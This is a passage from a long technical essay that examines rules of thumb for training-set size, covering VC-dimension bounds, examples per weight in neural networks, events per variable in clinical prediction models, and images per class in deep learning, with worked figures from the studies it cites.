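For sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, the known limits on the VC dimension are much further apart. The textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) notes that the VC dimension of networks with continuous units can be at least W², and that it may be very hard to constrain such a network with a reasonable number of examples. Cranmer's *Multivariate Analysis from a Statistical Point of View* quotes a range of W² to W⁴ from a review by Eduardo Sontag.

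| Type of network | VC dimension | With 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold units | Below 2W log₂(eN) | Below about 14,000 for 50 units |
| Piecewise linear units | Up to the order of W × depth × a logarithm | Order of 10,000 × a logarithm for ten layers |
| Sigmoid units | Between the orders of W² and W⁴ | A million to a trillion |
| Any units, 32-bit weights | At most 32W | At most 32,000 |

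Cranmer applied the sigmoid range to particle physics, where researchers train networks to separate the traces of a new particle from background events. A typical network in the field had between 100 and 1,000 weights. For 1,000 weights, W⁴ is 10¹², and Cranmer concluded that a reasonable bound on the error could require more than 10¹³ training examples. The usual training set had about 10⁵ examples.

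These networks had plenty of data by Widrow's rule, since 10⁵ examples supply between 100 and 1,000 per weight. The lower end of the VC range also requires only as many examples as physicists already used. With 100 weights, W² is 10,000, and ten examples per unit of VC dimension comes to 10⁵. The same theory can therefore give requirements that differ by a factor of 100 million for networks of the sizes Cranmer described.

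The largest estimates also assume weights with unlimited precision. If each of 1,000 weights occupies 32 bits, the VC dimension is at most 32,000, by the limit for finite classes in the previous section. Ten examples per unit of VC dimension would then mean 320,000 examples, about three times the usual training set instead of 100 million times.

The figure may be lower still for typical data. Cranmer, again citing Sontag's review, reports that a network can shatter only "incredibly special" sets of more than about 2W + 1 points, and suggests 2W + 1 as a more relevant measure of capacity. For 1,000 weights, the usual 10⁵ examples would be about 50 times this number. Cranmer also points out that physicists could better check a finished network by measuring its error on an independent test sample.

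### Thirty examples per weight

Later researchers proposed larger multipliers, but in answer to different questions. *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, by Amari, Murata and colleagues, examines when it helps to stop training early. In early stopping, the user sets aside some examples, monitors the network's error on them during training, and stops when that error is lowest. This can prevent overfitting, but it leaves fewer examples for training.

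They measured error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Their theory covers large samples from a source that the network can represent exactly. If training finds the best fit to the examples, average test loss exceeds the lowest possible value by W/(2m), and average training loss falls below it by the same amount, so the gap between them is W/m. Amari, Murata and colleagues note in the later, fuller version of this work, *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (1997), that this result does not depend on the network's architecture.

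The number of examples per weight therefore determines the gap, at least in large samples. At 10 examples per weight the gap is 0.1, at 30 it is about 0.033, and at 50 it is 0.02. The gap shrinks gradually, so the formula sets no threshold at which a sample becomes large enough.

The theory also shows that early stopping helps little in large samples. Even stopping at the best possible point would, on average, help only as much as removing half a weight from the network. In practice, the user has to estimate that point from examples that could have gone into training. For a network with about 100 weights, the best share to set aside is roughly 7%. By the theory's formula, setting aside that share makes the excess test loss about 14% larger than it would be after training on all the examples.

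The figure of 30 examples per weight comes from simulations by Amari and colleagues. They generated data from a "teacher" network and used it to train a "student" of the same design, with eight inputs, eight hidden units, four outputs and 108 weights. They ran 128 to 256 trials for each curve. Above 30 examples per weight, or about 3,240 examples, the student did best when it trained to the end on all the data. Below that ratio, the student overtrained, and early stopping improved the results considerably.

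This is useful advice about a training procedure, but it doesn't show that a network needs 30 examples per weight. A user with fewer can stop training early. The researchers observed that datasets in practical applications are often too small to provide more than 30 examples per weight. They also tested only one small network, on data from a source that it could match exactly.

### Fifty examples per weight

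The multiplier of 50 comes from research on discrete-choice models, which predict the option a person will pick from a small set, such as car, bus or train. *Is your dataset big enough?* (Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2018) tested whether ten examples per weight were enough for neural networks in this field. It stated the rule without the 90% target or the condition on training error.

They first simulated choices from nine known models. In each simulation, 1,000 hypothetical people made ten choices among three options with two attributes each. The researchers used held-out data to select the number of hidden units, which gave networks with 43 to 83 weights. They then trained these networks on samples of increasing size and fitted a curve to the networks' performance. They considered a sample large enough once the curve's slope fell below 10⁻⁵ per additional example.

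This took between 1,800 and 3,000 examples, or 22 to 54 per weight, and they recommended 50 to be safe. For three real datasets, they reported ratios of 27 to 31. The 31 appears to be a mistake, because the figures for that dataset are 3,400 examples and 133 weights, or about 26 per weight. As a check, they looked for the smallest sample that came within 2% of the performance on the full dataset, which gave 25 to 47 examples per weight across all twelve datasets.

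In these experiments, performance kept improving well beyond ten examples per weight. However, the exact number needed per weight depends on how performance is measured. The researchers mainly used log-likelihood, which depends on the probability the network gives to each choice, because it is the standard measure in their field. When they counted only correct predictions, smaller samples were enough, although ten examples per weight still seemed somewhat too few.

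If excess loss follows the formula W/(2m), the slope criterion also implies that larger networks need fewer examples per weight. The slope of the curve then has a size of W/(2m²), and setting this to a fixed value makes m proportional to the square root of W. A network with four times as many weights would need only twice as many examples, which halves the ratio. The results are consistent with this. The smallest networks, with 43 weights, had ratios of 47 to 54, while those with 83 weights had ratios of 22 to 37. The larger networks were also learning a different kind of choice model, so network size may not be the only cause. Still, ratios measured on networks with around 50 weights are weak evidence for the ratio a network with 50,000 weights would need.

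The networks with 83 weights needed 3,000 examples when the data was cleanest but only 1,800 when it was noisiest. Devroye and Lugosi's results, described in the previous section, suggest that noisier data should require more examples, because noisy labels make it harder to get within a fixed distance of the best possible error. Alwosheel and colleagues instead measured when additional data stopped making much difference. They argue that noisy choices contain less information for the network to learn, so the curve flattens sooner.

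The rule is also difficult to apply in practice because it requires the number of weights, which Alwosheel and colleagues chose by training networks on the data. They suggest running a small study first, relying on earlier publications, or checking the sample size afterwards. The choice of network size can greatly change the number of examples required. On one simulated dataset, networks with more than four hidden units performed about as well as the network with four, but the rule would require 2,150 examples for four hidden units and 4,150 for eight.

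| Examples per weight | What the number marks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels that a threshold unit can store with certainty | Proof for points in general position |
| 2 | Random labels that a single threshold unit can fit on average | Proof for random examples |
| 10 | 90% correct on new examples, given 95% on training examples | Practical experience and simplified bounds |
| 30 | Early stopping no longer helps | Simulations with one network of 108 weights |
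| 50 | More data bring little further improvement | Twelve datasets and networks of 43 to 133 weights |
| 3,100 | Guaranteed 90% correct on new examples, given 95% on training examples | Theorem, for 1,000 weights and 50 threshold units |

### Oversized networks in the 1990s

All of these rules imply that a smaller network is safer for a fixed dataset. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (*What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, 1996) tested the common advice that a network should have fewer weights than there are training examples. They generated data from a random network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, which has 221 weights. They then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on these data, all large enough to reproduce the original network exactly.

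The researchers trained each network for 500,000 updates and repeated every setting ten times from different starting weights. They deliberately used no early stopping or other protection against overfitting. On average, larger networks did better than the ten-unit network at all three sample sizes, even though the ten-unit network matched the source and had no spare weights.

| Training examples | Per weight, ten hidden units | Size with lowest average test error | Per weight at that size |
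|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 30 hidden units (661 weights) | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 40 hidden units (881 weights) | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 40 hidden units (881 weights) | 23 |

This is probably because the larger networks were easier to train. None of the networks reached zero training error, although each had a setting of its weights that would achieve it. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and can get stuck where no small step helps much, and extra weights can provide ways out. Baum and Haussler's theorem assumes a network that already fits its training examples, so it doesn't account for this benefit.

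Lawrence and colleagues expected the advantage to disappear if training could find the best weights for the small network. In the experiment with 20,000 examples, it shrank when they compared the best of the ten runs instead of the average. With only 200 examples, no network did well. Training error was around a thousandth on their normalised scale, while test error was above a tenth. The larger networks had a somewhat lower test error, but they still had the gap between training and test error that the rules are meant to prevent. Networks with five to nine hidden units, which were smaller than the source network, did even worse.

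Other experiments from the same period did find serious overfitting. Lawrence and colleagues cite Müller and colleagues, whose networks of up to 256 weights overfitted strongly when they had few training examples. Amari and colleagues also found strong overfitting below 30 examples per weight. The training method may explain part of the difference. Amari and colleagues used conjugate gradients, a more powerful method, and trained to convergence, whereas Lawrence and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of simple updates.

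Reed and Marks explain that training usually starts with small weights, which make the network's output an almost linear function of its inputs. The function becomes more complex as the weights grow, so a large network may behave like a simple one if training stops before its weights have grown much. Peter Bartlett's bounds, which depend on the size of the weights, rest on a similar idea. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, found that networks with excess capacity generalise well when trained with simple updates and early stopping. One reason they give is that overfitting can vary across a model, and extra capacity helps the model fit regions where the true function bends sharply.

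In their most extreme test, Lawrence and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten people's faces from five photographs of each, or 50 training examples in all. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest had 18,210, or about 364 per example. The usual advice at the time was to avoid having more weights than examples, though large modern networks also do. The largest network had the lowest training and test errors, and training all the networks for twice as long made little difference.

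Widrow's rule would have required 182,100 photographs for that network. The test set had only 50 photographs, so a single mistake changed the error rate by two percentage points. The researchers still wanted to find solutions with as few weights as possible, and did not conclude that oversized networks are always better.

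## Events per predictor in clinical and statistical models

Logistic regression models in medicine usually have far fewer parameters than neural networks, but they often predict rare outcomes. A study may follow 10,000 patients and record only 50 deaths. Another thousand survivors would add little information about who is at risk, so medical researchers measure sample size in events instead of patients.

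In events per variable (EPV), the events are the patients in the smaller outcome group. If 9,000 of 10,000 patients die, the events are the 1,000 survivors. The parameter count covers every candidate predictor, including those the researchers considered but later dropped, and excludes the constant that sets the average risk.

A yes-or-no predictor needs one parameter, but a predictor with three categories needs two. *Factors associated with probable sarcopenic dysphagia* (2026), a study of swallowing problems in intensive care, has ten variables but 12 parameters, and reports 8.75 events per variable (EPV). Counting variables instead of parameters would have given 10.5, just above the usual minimum of 10. Continuous predictors fitted as curves need more parameters. A heart failure model in Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble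 machine learning techniques*, has 17 predictors but 44 parameters, because each of its nine continuous predictors is a curve with four.

### The trial behind the rule of ten

Frank Harrell and colleagues had suggested a minimum of 10 to 20 events per variable (EPV) on theoretical grounds before Peduzzi and colleagues ran *A simulation study of the number of events per variable*. Peduzzi's group started from a trial of 673 patients with heart disease. Within ten years 252 of them died, which gave an EPV of 36 with seven predictors. The group fitted a logistic regression to all the patients and treated its coefficients as the true values.

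They then drew 500 artificial samples at each of six EPV values: 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Every sample had 673 patients, and only the mix of deaths and survivors changed. An EPV of 2 meant 14 deaths and 659 survivors, and an EPV of 25 meant 175 deaths and 498 survivors.

At ten or more events per predictor, the average estimate of each coefficient was within about 10% of its true value. At two events per predictor, the average estimate for the number of diseased arteries was 40% too large. For every predictor, more than a third of the individual estimates were off by over 100%.

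These results don't show a sharp change at ten. Peduzzi and colleagues tested no values between five and ten, and even at 25, more than a fifth of the estimates for two predictors were off by over 100%. They used one dataset with no continuous predictors and noted that total sample size might also matter. At an EPV of ten, their samples contained 70 deaths and 603 survivors. A study with 70 deaths and 70 survivors has the same EPV but only about a fifth as many patients.

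### Why later simulations disagreed

Vittinghoff and McCulloch, in *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable* (2007), found many situations in which fewer than ten events per variable gave acceptable results. Courvoisier and colleagues, in *Performance of logistic regression modeling* (2011), found that serious problems could remain even with more than ten. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (2016), investigated why these findings differed by simulating 10,000 datasets for each of 465 scenarios.

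One reason was that the earlier studies had simulated different kinds of data. At the same EPV, the bias in a coefficient varies with the size of the true effect, the number of predictors and the total number of people. Coefficients were on average 7.8% too large in one group of scenarios with EPVs of 15 to 30, but only 4.8% too large in another group with lower EPVs of 12 to 18.

The other reason was separation, which happens when the predictors divide the events perfectly from the non-events. Suppose a small study includes six patients with diabetes, and they are the only ones who die. Raising the coefficient for diabetes always improves the fit, so there is no best finite value. The software stops at a very large number that depends on its settings. In small samples, separation can easily happen by chance.

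Researchers who run simulations usually discard separated datasets but differ in how they detect them. Van Smeden and colleagues compared several methods in a scenario with four events, four non-events and one predictor with a true coefficient of about 1.39.

| Treatment of separated datasets | Datasets discarded | Average estimate minus true value |
|---|---|---|
| Discard if a coefficient exceeds 3.9 in size | 16.6% | 0.19 |
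| Detect by repeated refitting, then discard | 8.1% | 0.57 |
| Discard if the software fails to converge, default settings | 5.1% | 1.67 |
| The same, with a stricter tolerance and more steps | 0.09% | 41.3 |
| Keep all datasets and use Firth's correction | None | 0.01 |

The apparent bias therefore ranges from slight to absurd at the same number of events per variable (EPV). Discarding datasets can also make the results look too good, because it removes the datasets with the strongest apparent effects. Peduzzi and colleagues excluded samples in which the model failed to converge, which left 377 of 500 at an EPV of two.

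Firth's correction adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite and pulls them slightly towards zero. It nearly eliminated the average bias across these simulations, including those with well below ten events per variable. Van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the rule of ten was weak.

### From coefficients to predictions

A doctor who uses a model to estimate a patient's risk needs an accurate probability, whether or not each coefficient is stable. In *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*, Van Smeden, Moons and colleagues (2018) tested how well EPV predicts the accuracy of these probabilities. They simulated 5,000 datasets for each of 4,032 scenarios, which varied in EPV (seven values from 3 to 50), event rate (four values from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2), number of candidate predictors (4, 8 or 12), and the strength and distribution of those predictors.

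They fitted nine versions of logistic regression to each dataset and tested them on a large new sample. Because they had generated the data, they knew every simulated patient's true risk and could measure how far the predicted risk was from it. EPV alone explained 28% to 44% of the variation in this error across scenarios. The sample size, event rate and number of candidate predictors, entered separately, explained 93% to 99%.

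EPV is calculated from the same three numbers, so the problem is how it combines them. With N people, an event rate of φ and P candidate parameters, EPV is Nφ/P. For ordinary logistic regression, the researchers' simulations give approximately

ln(mean squared error) = −0.59 − 1.06 ln N + 0.36 ln φ + 0.94 ln P

In this formula, the error falls with more people and rises with more candidate predictors, at close to the rates that EPV implies. But a higher event rate increases the error, even though it raises EPV, which should mean a better model. The error is smaller for rare outcomes because most risks are close to zero and the estimates vary less.

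For example, a study with eight candidate predictors and an EPV of 20 needs 320 people if half of them have the event, and the formula gives a typical error of about 8.2 percentage points. If one in 16 has the event, the study needs 2,560 people, and the typical error is about 1.9 points. But the second error is larger relative to the average risk, since 1.9 points is about 30% of 6.25%, while 8.2 points is about 16% of 50%.

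EPV did better on two other measures, the area under the curve (AUC) and the calibration slope. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person with the event than to one without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A calibration slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, which is a sign of overfitting. EPV explained 18% to 63% of the variation in these measures, depending on the fitting method, and the three separate numbers explained 19% to 70%.

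### Calculating a sample size instead

In *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed ratio of events to predictors with a set of calculations. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers calculate how many people they need to meet each of four goals: estimate the average risk precisely, keep the average error in individual risks small, limit overfitting of the coefficients, and keep the model's apparent fit close to its real fit. They then use the largest of the four numbers.

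An overfitted model gives predictions that are too extreme. Multiplying its coefficients by a shrinkage factor, S, that is below 1 corrects this. The overfitting calculation usually uses a target of S = 0.9, meaning that the coefficients should need to shrink by no more than 10%.

To estimate S, we start with the likelihood ratio statistic G², which measures how much better the model fits than one that gives everyone the same risk. Even a useless predictor increases G² by about 1 on average, through luck. With p parameters, about p of the total is luck, so

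S ≈ (G² − p)/G²

and S = 0.9 requires G² to be ten times the number of parameters. The next step is to convert G² into a sample size. The Cox–Snell R², a measure of fit, equals 1 − e^(−G²/n) for n people, so G² = −n ln(1 − R²). This is the fit on the data used to build the model. On new people, we expect only S times as much. If R² now stands for the fit expected on new people, substituting R²/S for the apparent fit gives

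n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

The formula needs a value for R² before the study begins, usually from an earlier model of the same outcome. The table shows the result for 20 parameters and S = 0.9.

| Event rate | Expected R² | People required | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | About 1,700 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 0.05 | About 3,500 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 0.20 | About 800 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.10 | About 1,700 | 42.5 |

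Weak predictors require more data because chance accounts for a larger share of their apparent fit. At an event rate of 10%, ten events per parameter meet the target only if R² is at least 0.086. For a yes-or-no outcome, the maximum of this R² is below 1. It is about 0.48 when 10% of people have the event, so an R² of 0.10 is about a fifth of the maximum.

In the first case, with an event rate of 10% and an R² of 0.10, the other calculations require fewer people. Estimating the average risk to within five percentage points takes about 140. Keeping the average error in individual risks to five points takes about 520, and limiting the exaggeration in the model's apparent fit takes about 780. The overfitting calculation therefore sets the minimum at 1,700. If the researchers want to keep the average error in individual risks to two points, the minimum rises to about 2,800.

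### Trees and other flexible models

Riley's formulas are for regression models, whose parameters are easy to count. Other methods can find curves and combinations of predictors that nobody specified in advance. In 2014, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg compared several of these methods with logistic regression in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. The AUC of logistic regression stabilised at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines were unstable and over-optimistic even with more than 200 events per variable.

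Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues tested whether Riley's formula for the error in individual risks also works for methods based on decision trees, which sort patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines many trees grown on random samples of the data. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

One of their datasets had ten predictors for 217,216 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. About 6.3% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers fitted a model to the full dataset, treated its predictions as the true risks and used them to simulate deaths. They then trained models on smaller samples, repeating each test 1,000 times. The table shows the median error when each method learned from data generated by its own kind of model, a setup that should favour it.

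| Sample size from the formula | Target error (points) | Logistic regression | Boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 2.0 | 1.56 | 2.37 | 6.23 |
| 2,005 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.89 | 5.96 |
| 4,225 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 5.70 |
| 8,138 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.25 | 5.45 |
| 15,105 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 5.24 |

Boosting usually needed two to three times the recommended sample, and more for the stricter targets. The random forest never came close to the targets, even with more than 12 times the sample recommended for a two-point error. This was partly because it used the share of trees that predicted death as its probability, and with so few deaths this share was usually zero.

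The second dataset had 54,081 heart failure patients, of whom 11.3% died within 30 days. Boosting met the targets of 3 and 2 points at the recommended sizes but narrowly missed the target of 1.5, with a median error of 1.79. The researchers had calculated these sizes from the 44 parameters of the model with curves. Sizes based on the 17 predictors would have been about 2.4 times smaller. Boosting may therefore have needed no extra data because the calculation already allowed for a more complex model. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues suggest applying the formula to boosting in this way, by including extra parameters for curves and interactions.

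They also used a model with 320 parameters, including interactions between every pair of predictors, to simulate deaths in the first dataset. With 15,105 patients, there were about 95 deaths for each of the ten predictors but only three for each parameter in the model that generated the data. No method had a median error below two points.

Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) came to almost the opposite conclusion in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*. They trained random forests and two kinds of boosting on samples of many sizes from 13 health datasets, each with about 250,000 to 4.7 million records. In their main examples, they considered a sample large enough if a boosted model had an 80% chance of reaching at least 85% of the AUC it achieved with the full training data.

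| Dataset | Parameters | Records needed | Their calculator | Riley's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian health survey | 11 | 100 | 855 | 3,667 |
| Canadian COVID-19 records | 47 | 670 | 450 | 19,168 |
| Washington hospital discharges, 2007 | 11,000 | 1,410 | 444 | 662,957 |

Mitsakakis and colleagues argue that Riley's method and the EPV rules greatly overestimate how much data these models need. But their target is modest, at 85% of the best possible AUC. If the best possible AUC is 0.80, the target is 0.68. Guessing gives 0.5, so a model that just meets the target keeps only 60% of the improvement over guessing. With a 90% target, Riley's method still gave a median of about 30 times the required sample for one type of boosting.

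AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients. In the COVID-19 data, about one record in 68 had the event, so 670 records contain about ten events. A model trained on them may rank patients fairly well but give badly wrong probabilities. Mitsakakis and colleagues did not test how accurate the probabilities were, whereas Riley's method chooses sample sizes to make them accurate. Sample sizes chosen for ranking are too small to support telling a patient that their risk is 3% rather than 6%.

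### Counting only the final predictors

Researchers often apply the rule of ten to the predictors left at the end of the analysis. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, compared 151 premature babies who developed a catheter-related bloodstream infection with 302 who did not. They tested 40 candidate predictors one at a time and kept the eight that had a statistically significant link to infection. They divided 151 by eight, reported 18.9 events per variable, and noted that this exceeded ten. Dividing by all 40 candidates gives 3.8. They trained the models on 70% of the babies, which leaves about 2.6 infections per candidate.

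The 32 dropped predictors still contribute to overfitting, because the researchers used the infection data to decide which ones to drop. If none of the 40 had a real link to infection, two would still pass a 5% significance test on average. Those that pass also tend to look stronger than they are. In van Smeden and colleagues' simulations, eliminating predictors by their p-values generally made predictions worse than keeping them all, even when half the candidates were noise. Stahl (2024), in *New horizons in prediction modelling using machine learning*, warns that choosing predictors by their correlation with the outcome before fitting a model can cause overfitting.

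Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Perioperative machine learning models with SHAP interpretation for predicting adverse outcomes*, assumed that their final model for breast cancer patients would have six predictors and so need 60 events, or 10 per predictor. At an expected event rate of 20%, that required 300 patients. They considered their training set of 310 patients sufficient, but only 55 of them had the outcome. The study lists 34 patient characteristics. If all of these were candidate predictors, there were about 1.6 events for each.

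Some researchers count patients instead of events. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* (2026) based its sample size on ten patients per variable and analysed 115 patients. Only 18 had the outcome, so the six-predictor model had three events per predictor. The paper acknowledges the mistake and presents the model as exploratory.

Riley's method is open to the same error. *Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia* (2026) entered only the three predictors in its final model and reported a minimum of 119 patients. The study had 97 patients, with 41 events, and the paper noted that this was below the minimum but still gave an EPV of 13.7. The reported minimum also seems too low. With the paper's inputs of three parameters, an R² of 0.10 and S = 0.9, the overfitting formula alone gives about 255 patients.

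*Identification of clinical predictors for functional recovery in patients with thoracolumbar fractures* (2026) shows the correct way to count predictors. The final model has eight, but the researchers divided their 206 events by all 23 candidates and reported an EPV of about nine, below their target of 15. Dividing by the final eight would have given almost 26.

### The case for a simple minimum

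Several findings support using a minimum number of events per variable (EPV) as a warning sign, but they don't show that a study with an EPV of ten has enough data. Very low ratios cause trouble in ordinary logistic regression, and EPV tracks overfitting and the loss of AUC nearly as well as its three components do separately. *A simulation study of sample size*, which examined models built from the combined data of several medical centres, still recommends an EPV of at least ten. Riley's calculation often gives a number near ten when about 10% of people have the outcome.

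A minimum number of events per predictor may also be too strict for some purposes. Vittinghoff and McCulloch argued for relaxing it when researchers add predictors only to check that other differences between patients don't explain a result. The researchers then care about only one coefficient, and the other predictors are there to adjust it.

EPV is also easier to check, because it needs only the number of events and the number of candidate parameters. A reader who sees that a study had 151 infections and 40 candidates can work out that it had fewer than four events for each. Riley's calculation depends on an R² that nobody knows before the study. With 20 parameters, assuming an R² of 0.20 instead of 0.10 reduces the required sample from about 1,700 people to 800, and readers may have no way to tell which assumption was reasonable.

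## Examples per class, and how learning curves test the number

Engineers in pattern recognition, who built early systems for reading characters and sorting signals, used a ratio similar to events per variable. They divided the number of training examples in each class by the number of features, the measurements that describe each example. The two ratios are equal when there are two classes of equal size and one parameter per feature. But the engineers wanted to classify new examples correctly and had little interest in the coefficients.

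Foley (1972), in *Considerations of sample and feature size*, worked out how far training error understates test error for two classes with normally distributed features. The gap was large with fewer than three examples per class for each feature. Jain and Chandrasekaran (1982) are the usual source for a stricter rule of at least ten examples per class for each feature. With two classes, that is 20 examples per feature, which for a linear classifier nearly matches Vapnik's 20 per unit of VC dimension.

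The pattern-recognition blog 37steps calls a 1991 paper by Raudys and Jain the classic study of small samples. *On training sample size and complexity of artificial neural net classifier* (Jain and Raudys, 1992) tabulates how much a limited sample raises the error of Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the weighted sum of features that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class. The table below converts the paper's results for eight features into error rates.

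| Examples per class | Per feature | Test error if the best possible is 10% | Test error if the best possible is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 21.9% | 6.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| 40 | 5 | 11.8% | 1.5% |
| 80 | 10 | 10.9% | 1.2% |

These results support using the ratio of examples per class to features. When the best possible error is 10% and each class has one example per feature, the test error is 2.22 times the best possible with three features and 2.15 times with 50, so the number of features hardly matters once the ratio is fixed. With ten examples per feature in each class, the limited sample adds little error.

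The calculation assumes normal distributions and a linear classifier, though. Jain and Raudys also give results for the Parzen window classifier, which compares a new case with every training example and gives nearby ones more weight. With eight features and 80 examples per class, its error was between 1.65 and 2.28 times the best possible, depending on the problem and the setting. With 400 examples per class, or 50 per feature, the range was 1.29 to 2.14.

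### Peaking

Dropping features raises the ratio of examples to features, as collecting more examples does, and it sometimes lowers the test error. Engineers use the term "peaking" for performance that improves as they add features and then gets worse. A fitted classifier has to estimate a weight from the sample even for a useless feature, which an ideal classifier could ignore, and errors in the weights add up.

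A simple approximation for Fisher's discriminant shows how this works. With k features and N examples in each class,

test error ≈ Φ(−δ / (2√T)), where T = (1 + 2k/(δ²N)) × 2N/(2N − k)

Here δ is the distance between the class averages, in units of the spread within a class, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first factor in T accounts for the extra error from estimating the class averages, and the second accounts for the extra error from estimating how the features vary together. With unlimited data, T is 1.

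Suppose the first feature adds 3 to δ², and each further feature adds half as much as the one before.

| Features | Best possible error | Test error, 20 examples per class | Test error, 200 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 16.3% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 11.0% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| 30 | 11.0% | 30.9% | 12.5% |

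With 20 examples per class, four features are best, and using 30 features more than doubles the error. With 200 examples per class, about seven features are best, and using 30 adds little error. The best number of examples per class for each feature is therefore five in the smaller sample and nearly 30 in the larger one.

The best number of features also depends on how useful the later features are. Jain and Raudys report that when all features are about equally informative, the best number is close to N − 1, or roughly one example per class for each feature. In one of their experiments with a small neural network, where each added feature was only slightly less useful than the one before, the error did not peak.

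### The counts of 5,000 and 1,000

Ratios of this kind give huge numbers for images if every pixel value counts as a feature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, so ten examples per feature in each class would mean about 1.5 million photographs per class. The rules of thumb for deep learning ignore the number of features and give a fixed number of examples.

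The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) gives a rough rule of thumb, "as of 2016", of 5,000 examples per class, with 10 million in total for human-level performance. The first threshold is per class and the second is for the whole dataset, so a dataset with 5,000 examples per class reaches 10 million only if it has 2,000 classes. A project with two classes would need 5 million examples of each to reach the same total.

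Warden traced the figure of 1,000 examples per class to the ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. He recalled that each category had a little under 1,000 images, and that most of those he had looked at had around 700 or 800. Since early networks such as AlexNet learned well from these images, he concluded that about 1,000 per class is enough.

The dataset's figures are higher. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the version used from 2012 had 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Because the average of 1,281 is so close to the maximum, at most 37 of the 1,000 classes can have had 800 images or fewer. Class sizes in the 2010 version ranged more widely, from 668 to 3,047, but the average was still 1,261. Warden's example therefore shows that about 1,300 images per class were enough for AlexNet,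 but not that 1,000 are necessary. Warden reported getting by with fewer, though training from scratch became harder in the low hundreds. He thought ten or twenty could be enough for a network already trained on similar pictures.

The total number of images also matters. Jain and Raudys pointed out that all classes share the weights in a network's first layers, so those weights learn from every training example. AlexNet's first layers learned from nearly 1.3 million photographs, while a ten-class project that follows Warden's rule has 10,000.

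Neither count takes account of the size of the model. According to a reader's comment under Warden's post, AlexNet has about 60 million weights, which works out at 0.02 images per weight. Experiments by Eric Baum, which Jain and Raudys describe, give some support for ignoring size. Baum used a network with ten hidden units to label random points, then trained other networks on 4,400 of them. Networks with 10, 20, 40 and 80 hidden units had test errors of 10.8%, 12.2%, 13.0% and 14.3%. The error rose by only a third as size increased eightfold. If error were proportional to weights per example, it would have risen about eightfold too. Baum concluded that the difficulty of the problem mattered more than the size of the network. Size still had some effect, since reaching an error of about 5% took 8,800 examples with 20 hidden units and 35,200 with 80, although Jain and Raudys regard the 20-unit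 result as an anomaly.

### Experiments with images per class

In *How much data is needed to train a medical image deep learning*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015) trained the image classifier GoogLeNet to recognise six body regions in CT scans. They used training sets of 5 to 200 images per class, repeated each experiment ten times, and tested the networks on 1,000 new images per class. The table shows the average accuracy and the results for three of the regions.

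| Images per class | All six regions | Neck | Brain | Pelvis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0% | 21.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 30.6% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 51.5% | 80.0% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
| 50 | 77.2% | 99.3% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| 100 | 89.7% | 99.7% | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| 200 | 95.7% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 88.5% |

Random guessing among six classes would be right 17% of the time. The first result is lower because Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right class a score above 95%. Accuracy also varied greatly by body region, reaching 99% on necks with 50 images but staying below 90% on pelvises with 200. On this task, average accuracy was almost 96% with 200 images per class, a fifth of Warden's number, and 97.25% with 1,000. Using five times as many images therefore removed only about a third of the remaining errors.

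For a similar task, Roth, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Anatomy-specific classification of medical images using deep convolutional nets*, trained a network on 4,298 CT images from five anatomical classes, about 860 per class. Its error rate was 5.9%, higher than the 4.3% that Cho and colleagues got with 200 per class. The two studies used different classes and networks, and Cho's group had left out the slices between regions, which are the hardest to label.

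Shahinfar, Meek and Falzon (2020), in *How many images do I need?*, ran a larger experiment on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in Australia, the Serengeti and Wisconsin. For each place they set up eight classes: six common animals, empty scenes, and a mixture of other species. They trained six networks on 10, 20, 50, 150, 500 and 1,000 images per class. All six had already been trained on ImageNet, so the experiment does not show how many images a network needs to learn from scratch.

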